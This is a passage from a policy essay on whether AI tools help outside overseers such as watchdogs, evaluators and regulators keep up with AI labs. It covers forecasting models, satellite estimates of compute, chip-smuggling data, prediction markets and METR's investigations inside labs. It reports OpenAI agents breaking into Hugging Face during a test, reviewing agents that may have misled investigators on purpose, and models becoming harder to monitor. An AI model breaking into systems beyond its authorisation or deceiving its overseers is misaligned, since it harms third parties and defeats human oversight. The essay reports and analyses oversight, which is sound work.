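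Testers can get access before a model's launch. In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. The June order, as Anthropic described it, would then have shut out the British institute's staff because they are foreign nationals in US terms. A foreign government's access can therefore depend on permission from both the developer and the developer's government.

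Since September Anthropic has gone further and brought in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. METR and SecureBio are non-profits, so civil society has a place in the inner layer. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry, and he wants a law requiring them.

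But evaluators are given a model to test it. METR may learn how well an internal model reasons, or whether it lies about its actions, and warn the public. That is valuable, but it doesn't let a consumer group use the same model to predict how a merger will affect prices. Most of the regulators, charities and journalists who could use a strong reasoning or forecasting tool are not AI evaluators, so they have to choose between public and open-weight models.

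### Can an open-weight model catch up?

The June order took Fable 5 away from its customers within hours, which is a good argument for open weights, because a downloaded copy can't be withdrawn. That is also true of copies downloaded by criminals. Open models also lag behind the strongest closed ones, and Mantic has tested one way to reduce the lag. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, its guest post for Thinking Machines, describes how Mantic used that company's training service to fine-tune (further train) gpt-oss-120b on forecasting alone.

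Mantic had an AI system write about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen before a given date. The questions came from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge ended, so the team knew the answers but the model did not. Research agents collected evidence on each question in advance, and the model received a fixed summary of it.

The model answered by describing scenarios, each with a weight and a spread of dates on which the event might happen. Software then used these to calculate the chance that the event would happen before the deadline. Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.3 to a quick scenario, where the event has an 80% chance of happening in time, and 0.7 to a slow one, where the chance is 10%. The forecast is 0.3 × 0.8 plus 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%.

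The model made eight separate attempts at each question, and each attempt was rewarded according to its Brier score. Training adjusted the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If the event happened, an attempt that gave 60% had a squared error of 0.16 and one that gave 31% had an error of 0.48, so training favoured the reasoning behind the 60%. On any single question this could reinforce worse reasoning, because unlikely things sometimes happen, but the luck mostly averages out over thousands of questions. Mantic also tried rewarding the model with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, but training was less stable, perhaps because that score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

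The team tested the fine-tuned model on questions from Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, using the same scale as its study of model mixes, on which a constant 50% scores 0. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. This means the probability it typically gave to the outcome that occurred rose from about 65% to about 69%. Most events in such questions don't happen, so someone who answered 18.8% every time, the share that came true in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

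Mantic's scaffold contributed more than the training did. Without the research summaries and scenario software, fine-tuning improved the score by 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them. An organisation that downloads the same model but has no good research system would get much worse forecasts, however it trained the model.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the claim that the model caught up with Gemini 3 Pro:

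- The test had only 113 questions, all from one past tournament, and Aitchison and colleagues, who report the same experiment in their paper on combining models, give no margins of error, so a slight lead over Gemini 3 Pro may be luck.
- The questions in the training set were different from those in the test, but they covered an overlapping period. Some were about events up to December 2025, and the test questions had settled by July. The fine-tuned model could have picked up hints about how 2025 turned out. The effect may be small, since the training rewarded forecasts and did not teach the model to memorise news.
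- The model has not shown the same skill on questions about the future. Mantic's strong results in live Metaculus tournaments in 2025 came from systems without fine-tuning.
- Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's best model. Mantic published the experiment in March 2026, and Gemini 4 has come out since.

The rise from 38.6 to 45.8 is more convincing than the comparison with Gemini, because the difference is larger and both scores come from the same model, before and after training. The fine-tuned model was also useful in combination with closed ones. It supplied two of the forecasts in the best five-forecast mix that Aitchison and colleagues found, and leaving it out lowered the score by about 0.6 points. In mixes of three models, it got about half the weight. An organisation that can afford a closed model might therefore still gain from adding a fine-tuned open one, because the two make different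 mistakes.

Fine-tuning can improve the research step as well. Thinking Machines describes how the company Chroma turned gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model in the same family, into a search agent called Context-1. The agent learned to break a question into targeted searches, keep the useful evidence and throw away the rest. It scored about 0.487, compared with 0.484 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.529 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a measure that combines how much of the relevant material an agent finds with how much of what it finds is relevant. Context-1 cost about a third of a cent per query, roughly a twentieth of Gemini's cost and an even smaller fraction of Claude's. At that price, a charity following 200 draft laws could run ten searches on each every week for about $6 a week.

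Running a trained model is much easier than training one. Mantic needed 10,000 questions with known answers, its own research agents, and engineers who could tell when the training was going wrong. A charity with three employees could not train such a model, but it might use one if a university or foundation paid for the training and published the model. The model would need retraining from time to time, because the closed models keep improving and their owners can also train them on resolved questions.

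## What outsiders can learn from public information

A watchdog with a good model still needs evidence to put into it. Outsiders usually get that evidence from open-source intelligence, such as satellite images, permits and customs records. People who expect AI tools to narrow the gap between outsiders and insiders hope that this evidence, together with public forecasts, can make up for the private files outsiders never see. Open-source intelligence works well for anything that is large, uses a lot of electricity or crosses a border. It is much weaker on what happens inside an AI lab, and the outsiders who learned most about that in 2026 did so because the labs gave them access.

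### Estimating computing power from a roof

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images and public documents to estimate that the site has about 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

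Cottier and Bye first worked out which buildings held AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, so they looked at cooling equipment rather than shape. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and modern AI servers pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, so their buildings need a lot of cooling equipment on the roof or alongside. The north zone has very little, so they excluded it, leaving four finished buildings with dense cooling.

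The next step was to turn cooling equipment into megawatts. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, has collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and its fans. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from things like lighting. The analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google site in Omaha, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site converts to about 212 megawatts. For the four Horinger buildings, the model gave 286 megawatts of IT power.

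A finished building may still be empty, so the dated log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* includes signs of activity in satellite images. In one image, water vapour seems to hang over a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when the blades are moving because the satellite records each colour at a different moment. The log also counts parked cars as a clue. On this evidence, three of the buildings were running by August. Epoch expects the fourth to start in December because the local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion check.

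Satellites can't show how many racks inside are full. Epoch therefore multiplied the power capacity by 76%, the reported occupancy rate for data centres in the Horinger area, which gave about 170 megawatts for the three running buildings. It inferred which chips they hold from its estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. It arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. By Huawei's own disclosures, a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the 910Cs are equivalent to about 80,000 H100s and the whole site to about 81,000. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the American site at the equivalent of 1,112,000 H100s, so this site has about 7% of its computing power.

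Much of the gap comes from assumptions about chips. Horinger has about 18% as much power as Colossus 2, with 170 megawatts against 946. It has only 7% as much computing capacity because Epoch estimates that Horinger has about 480 H100s' worth of computing per megawatt and Colossus 2 has about 1,180. Outsiders cannot tell from the roof whether Huawei has installed better chips than the sales records suggest, but if it has, Horinger's share is higher than 7%.

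Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 13% of Colossus 2 if the American figure is right. That range is narrow enough to show that Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, is far smaller than America's largest. Huawei's managers can look up how soon they could train a particular model there, but outsiders can estimate it only roughly, because a training run that takes three months at the top of the range would take about a year at the bottom.

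### How far to trust the method, and who can use it

Epoch estimates that a single power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but this test favors the model because Epoch had adjusted it using some of the same cases. Some errors have been larger. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. Having several kinds of evidence helps. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six separate figures for the power of each building, between 139 and 190 megawatts, and chose 147.

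Outsiders can use public information such as satellite images to check what companies tell the public. Earlier in the construction of Colossus 2, Tom's Hardware reported that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling, although its owner had claimed a gigawatt. The company did not have to cooperate and could not remove the finding before publication.

AI has made some of this work easier. Epoch's analysts often use AI tools to search local governments' permit databases, which differ from county to county. A permit for backup diesel generators usually lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. The analysts still do some searching by hand and identify the equipment in the images themselves. But a small group can now look for permits in fifty counties even if it can't spare anyone to learn each county's website.

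Epoch publishes its results for free, along with its method and the spreadsheet behind the Horinger figure. In remarks to 404 Media quoted by TechSpot, Epoch senior researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain said a public resource is worth having because insiders have a lot of proprietary data that many people lack.

Richer organisations can use public information and also buy better data. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) introduce a database of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the industry. They put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts and note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15, so public sources alone do not lead everyone to the same answer. Most of the original documents are in Chinese, and several of the largest owners have never listed on a stock exchange, so they have to disclose much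 less. AI translation probably helps small organisations more than firms that already employ Chinese speakers, but it can't provide accounts that nobody has published.

### Chips that appear in one country's records and not in another's

Outsiders can also look for signs of chip smuggling in customs records, because the exporting and importing countries should both record the same cargo. US export controls forbid the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can evade them by sending chips through a third country. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of about $3.2 billion.

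Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives the period as April 2024 to June 2025 and adds a second clue, which is that China's imports cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, the price range of AI servers. At those prices, $3.8 billion would buy roughly 25,000 to 48,000 machines. Stewart says the pattern is consistent with established smuggling cases but does not prove that anyone diverted the chips. Two countries' figures can differ for innocent reasons, since one may record where goods were made while the other records where the ship was going next. Such differences are common, but only an unusually large one could explain a sixfold gap in such an expensive product.

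The inference also depends on at least one truthful customs declaration. In October 2026 Malaysia seized $12.2 million worth of AI servers that the shippers had declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). If smugglers declare servers falsely when they leave Malaysia but correctly when they reach China, they produce the gap that Juniewicz found. If they also lie on arrival, neither country records the goods as servers, and an analyst sees nothing odd.

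Totals like these do not identify anyone, so investigators who want names have to go through individual records. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit in Washington that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company ownership records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders had diverted to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

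C4ADS says its figures are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips the documents explicitly mention. The shipments it traced are worth less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures, though the two studies cover different periods and routes. Outsiders can therefore estimate the size of the trade without knowing who is behind it, or prove a small part of it case by case. A customs service that can open crates and question shippers could do both.

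Other evidence is public only because a government or a reporter first got it by other means. Epoch AI's broader estimate of chip smuggling relies mainly on journalism and on criminal indictments, which prosecutors write with the help of search warrants. Some sellers make little effort to hide. WireScreen, which sells research on Chinese businesses, found several firms that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* adds that Chinese companies advertise such chips on their websites and in product catalogues. On 16 November, after reports linking Chinese imports of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore, the US began requiring licences for semiconductor shipments to those two countries and three others.

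### What outsiders miss, and what others can hide or fake

Epoch estimates that its map covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The missing capacity includes many sites under 100 megawatts, which may get no news coverage and which nobody has a strong reason to look for. The map is best where local governments put permits online. Without permits, analysts have little idea what a company plans to build until construction starts, and even published plans can change.

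Some data centres are hard to assess from satellite images. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power, but a company that wanted privacy might pay extra for it. A company could also install more cooling than it needs, to appear to have more computing capacity than it does. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that several organisations were using such images before anyone had published a basic assessment of what the images can and cannot show.

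Satellite images also cannot show who is using the computers or what for. Epoch lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, alongside its owner, but such contracts are often secret. An outsider who knows that 946 megawatts are in use does not know whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Governments and image companies can also cut off access to satellite images. Counting fans takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which few companies sell, and the governments that license those companies can limit what they release. In March 2025 the US temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but each pixel is ten metres across, too coarse to pick out a 5.5-metre fan. Those images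 are good for seeing when someone clears a field or puts up a building.

AI-generated images are getting harder to spot. According to a December 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults were right roughly 71% of the time when they judged images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator. With generators that came out in 2025 or later, their success rate dropped to 54%, and guessing would give 50%. Forged images matter less to an analyst who buys directly from a satellite company than to a journalist who finds pictures on social media. Scanned permits and company letters are easier targets for forgers, since an AI research agent may collect hundreds of documents and trust them all equally. Organisations with few staff are the most exposed, because checking where a document came from takes time and AI does not yet reliably make it faster.

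### Public forecasts and who pays for them

Public forecasts spare an organisation from collecting evidence itself. Anyone can read Metaculus forecasts for free, and a charity can use them without taking anything away from a bank. Economists call such resources public goods, which tend to be undersupplied because each user would rather somebody else paid for them.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* describes prizes of $175,000 a year for its AI tournaments. Most of the money goes to the seasonal tournaments, which pay out $50,000 each and which anyone may join at any time. The summer 2026 tournament had 300 to 500 questions, so the prize money came to between $100 and $167 a question. That is a cheap way to get a lot of forecasts on each question. But the questions come from the Metaculus community and cover what its members want to know, so a watchdog following 200 draft laws could not expect to find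 many of them there.

In prediction markets, people who know more profit at the expense of people who know less, and everyone else can read the resulting price for free. This works for elections and interest rates, which many people want to bet on. Hardly anyone wants to bet on whether a particular factory will exceed its pollution limit next summer, so a well-informed trader would have almost nobody to win money from.

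A sponsor could subsidise a prediction market on such a question. The economist Robin Hanson designed an automatic trader that always offers to buy or sell at some price, with the sponsor covering its losses. On a yes-or-no question that opens at 50%, those losses are at most b × ln 2, where b is a number the sponsor chooses. A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases the possible winnings. With b set at $1,000, the sponsor can lose at most $693, which is also the most that all the traders together can win from it. That is little pay for reading a long bill and predicting how a committee will vote. Even so, markets on all 200 draft laws could cost the watchdog up to $138,600, while FutureSearch's tool could forecast each law once, at high effort, for $400 to $1,000 in total.

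A regulator that opens a prediction market on whether a named factory will break the law also reveals its interest to the factory's owner. It can ask an AI tool the same question without alerting the owner, although the company that runs the tool will see the question.

Insider trading in a prediction market can give outsiders information that a company would rather keep private. Suppose people had been betting in September on whether OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Staff who had seen the safety tests would have known more than anyone else in the market. If one of them had bet heavily against a release and pushed the price from 70% to 30%, a journalist watching the market would have had a warning before OpenAI confirmed the decision.

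But the people on the other side of those bets would have lost their money. If they expect it to happen again, they will bet less or stop, and the next insider will find few people to trade with. The price will then contain little information. Even an informative price does not show why traders made their bets, so the journalist could not have told whether it moved because of a failed safety test, a rumour, or a rich trader trying to make the model look doomed. Such manipulation costs least in small markets, where a few thousand dollars can move the price. Insiders may also be able to change the outcome they have bet on, for example by delaying a release by a week.

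The ForecastBench results showed that market prices are accurate where many people trade. But a cheap AI forecaster is more useful for most of a regulator's questions.

### Evidence that only the labs hold

Outsiders cannot tell from satellite images whether a model lied to the people monitoring it, or how much of a lab's research its AI systems now do. METR investigated both kinds of question in 2026 by working inside the companies. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the terms of that assessment.

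| | At OpenAI | At Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days, over three visits | Eleven weeks |
| People | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | Equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff |
| Payment from the company | None | None |
| Free use of its models | About $400,000 in credits | Yes, mostly for analysing data |
| Evidence | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over 70,000 messages and files, talks with nine researchers | Internal data on tests, computing, staffing and AI use, about 15 interviews |
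| What the company could remove from the report | Any non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Any non-public information |

Broadband Breakfast reported that Frazier, who criticised the OpenAI terms at the September panel, also said the investigators lacked some of the relevant files. According to METR's report, refusing payment is METR's own policy.

The report gives a more favorable account of OpenAI's file sharing than Frazier did. OpenAI first shared about 285 records, selected with its own search. After METR pointed out how incomplete they were, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much larger set. The investigators then took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board where the agents had coordinated. They could not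 question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

Frazier said that nobody knows how deep the hack went into OpenAI's systems, a complaint that fits the agreed scope better than the files. The seven questions OpenAI and METR agreed on, one of which OpenAI added, did not cover how far the breach extended, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. METR had six days, and according to The Decoder it had earlier acknowledged that a full inquiry into such an incident could take weeks or months.

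The investigation also shows how AI can help a small team work through a large amount of evidence. Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, more than three people could read in a year, so the team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read them and pick out what mattered. METR says the job would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time it had. The $400,000 works out at about $300 a record, although some of it went on other experiments. OpenAI also raised the team's usage limit tenfold and switched off safety filters that had blocked the work. A charity with $20,000 a year for AI could have paid for a twentieth of the work, and only if the safety filters hadn't blocked it.

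The AI's help was unreliable. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis that was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the main findings. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, some of which were copies of itself. METR could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. People had to check the agents' work, but there was so much that they could check only part of it.

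METR's team had more time at Anthropic, but the public saw less of what it found. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the removal, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

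Anthropic's reason is somewhat persuasive, because a paper that explains exactly how a lab doubled its pace would be more useful to a racing actor than to a charity. But without that explanation, readers must take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR's main measurement, which put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, came from Anthropic's own version of a capability index that Epoch AI publishes. Adding other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can follow the public index, but they have much less evidence for judging METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

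Inside access revealed something that a careful reader of public documents would have missed. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, and METR saw the private version. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It called a higher figure plausible, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

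METR gets this kind of access because companies choose to give it, and it lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among those it has worked with. In the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledges that its investigators worried while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

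## Do staff, skill and authority matter more than tools?

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI this summer and worked out in some detail how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR, which led the work, cannot fine OpenAI or order it to change anything. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to do both in August. But it learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. His complaint appears in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. On the institutions view, this gap between the people who know what happened and the people who can act on it matters more than who owns the best tool.

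### What the overseers have to work with

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department office that tests new AI models, gets $10 million a year, which Anthropic spends in a little over two hours at that rate. The office was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until recently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

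The comparison with Anthropic exaggerates the problem, because Anthropic spends its compute money on training and running models, and an overseer doesn't have to train one. But an overseer needs people who can judge whether a company's evidence is sound, and the EU has struggled to hire them. About half a year before the first EU rules for advanced models took effect in August 2025, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff at the EU's AI Office. Only about 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act, while the British institute had more than 150 people. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that at least two of the Office's staff had since left for the British institute.

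The AI Office has grown since then. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the unit a few days before enforcement began. The Office plans to hire another 53 people, but some of them will run a scheme that lets companies test AI products under supervision (MLex, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*).

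| Overseer | People | Money | Hold over AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 150 around the start of 2025 | Roughly $80 million a year, before a recent increase | Tests what companies agree to share |
| US office (CAISSI) | Very few, with no permanent head | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Over 140, about 40 of them on AI safety | €46.5 million, a 2025 figure | Can demand documents and access to models, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

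All three could afford a good deal of AI help. METR's team had about $400,000 in free credits for reading OpenAI's records, equal to 4% of the American office's yearly budget and less than 1% of the EU figure. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in model credits, twice the £100 million of public money going into the laboratory. Few charities could expect such an offer, so a government's standing seems to help it get tools as well as use them. The gift also leaves the laboratory dependent on two companies that the British government is trying to oversee.

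Governments have been slower to change how their officials work. In October, an outside group chaired by a former head of the European Commission's civil service urged the Commission to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and run trials in two or three volunteer departments by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, today's AI will by then cost about a twentieth of what it did when the group reported. The group thought any efficiency gain would depend on administrative change.

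### Who gains most from AI help

Being unable to hire the best analysts would matter less to an overseer if AI made ordinary analysts nearly as good. Several experiments have tested whether it does, and their results are mixed.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park, Karger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a chatbot to consult. One group's chatbot, built on GPT-4-Turbo, was told to reason like a superforecaster. A second group's used the same model but was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model that gave no probabilities. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups' forecasts were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's.

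Bad advice helped about as much as good advice, but much of this was due to one unusual question. Without it, the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. With only six questions, a single one can change the result substantially. The team found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones. However, GPT-4-Turbo was a much worse forecaster than today's specialised systems. A poor forecaster who copies one of those systems gets close to a superforecaster's accuracy on ordinary questions, while a superforecaster who copies it gains almost nothing.

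Weaker workers gained more than the best ones in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of 5,172 customer-support agents. With an AI system suggesting replies during customer chats, agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The system had learned from past conversations, including the best agents', so it may have passed their habits on to everyone else.

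Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 management consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023). On tasks such as inventing a new shoe and planning its launch, GPT-4 improved the work of below-average consultants by 43% and that of the others by 17%. But on a business problem designed so that GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, consultants using AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. Many accepted the AI's wrong answer despite being well educated and well paid.

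*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave several hundred small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. On average, the adviser made no difference to their revenue and profits, but owners who had been doing well gained 15% or more, while those who had been doing badly lost roughly a tenth. Both groups used the adviser, but the struggling owners asked it about harder problems. They also had to choose among its suggestions and carry them out with little money.

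Experts can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown probably no longer holds, but offices that measure the value of their AI tools by asking staff may still be misled.

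These trials suggest that AI helps weaker performers most when the task is clear and they can use its answer unchanged. Stronger performers gain more when someone has to choose the right question or spot bad advice. An overseer does both kinds of work. Forecasting whether each of 200 draft laws will pass is mostly the first kind, so a charity with no forecaster would gain more from AI than a company with ten. Judging a company's 300-page argument that its new model is safe depends mostly on choosing questions and spotting bad advice, so the company's own experts probably gain more from AI than a newly hired official does.

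Metaculus's bot tournaments also give some support to the levelling view, because team size had almost no relation to accuracy. But the tournaments supply the questions and settle the answers, so they leave out the parts of the job where skill probably matters most. None of these trials compared whole organisations, and all of them used AI systems from 2025 or earlier.

### Knowing without power, and power without knowledge

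The British institute has more money and technical staff than its American counterpart, but it depends on the companies' cooperation. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that the institute would normally have tested first. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share the models with the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official described this as the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The request was only for a delay, but testing a model after its release cannot change the decision to release it.

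At the end of November, the directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The institute thinks that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham discussed the subject before a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham hopes for a deal among the G-20 countries in 2027.

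The institute's knowledge had some influence, since few watchdogs get a prime minister's attention so quickly. It led to a proposal for other countries to consider, because the largest AI companies are American and Britain alone has little power over them. A more accurate forecast of the danger would probably not have changed that.

The EU has the opposite problem. Its AI Office can demand documents, test models, order a company to fix a problem and take a model off the European market. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. In November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recorded, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. According to Uuk (2026), in *The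 EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Asking questions is a normal first step, and four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator. But there is a gap in the Office's powers over the summer's worst incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. That left the case in a legal grey area, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

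Even where the law clearly applies, the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Three European non-profits, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, pointed this out in an open letter to EU leaders in November. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims, such as those about computing power and test results. Satellite images could help check computing power, but only access to the model or the company's records would help check test results.

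The US testing office has trouble with its independence as well as its budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The office then stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will lead to altered or suppressed findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the office more attention and money. Better tools would not help the public much if the office kept the results to itself.

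A coalition of American civil society groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, has asked the Senate for enforceable government safety standards and compulsory independent audits. In their September letter, published by ARI (2026), one of the groups, they argue that the companies' voluntary openness is not enough because the companies decide how far it goes. Authority therefore affects what an overseer can find out as well as what it can do about it.

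### The office that Congress closed

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 so that members would have their own source of technical analysis and not have to rely on the government's experts or on lobbyists. By the 1990s the office had about 140 full-time staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. A board of twelve members of Congress, six from each party, oversaw its work, and outside specialists advised on each study. It produced about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to shrink government cut off its funding, and the office closed.

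Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment called it slow and said other congressional agencies did similar work. Some Republicans also remembered its 1984 paper, which was sceptical of President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. When the office closed, Congress kept all its legal powers but lost most of the people who could tell it what a new technology would do. Other agencies have since taken over part of the work.

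Both sides of the argument about tools can cite this case. Those who stress institutions can point out that the office was closed even though its analysis was respected and cheap, because an overseer survives only as long as someone with power supports it. Those who stress tools can reply that an AI research system has no payroll for a hostile majority to cut. Any congressional office can now buy a passable first draft of a technology assessment for a few dollars, whatever the leadership thinks.

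The old office gave members of both parties the same report on a subject they had agreed to study. The draft would lack this. If every member's staff asks an AI system its own question in its own words, each side may get a competent answer that the other has no reason to accept.

### How much cheap analysis can replace

The best evidence that AI can stand in for missing staff is METR's use of agents to read OpenAI's records. For an overseer with 40 specialists, such agents might do the work of dozens of extra readers, but someone would still have to check their work.

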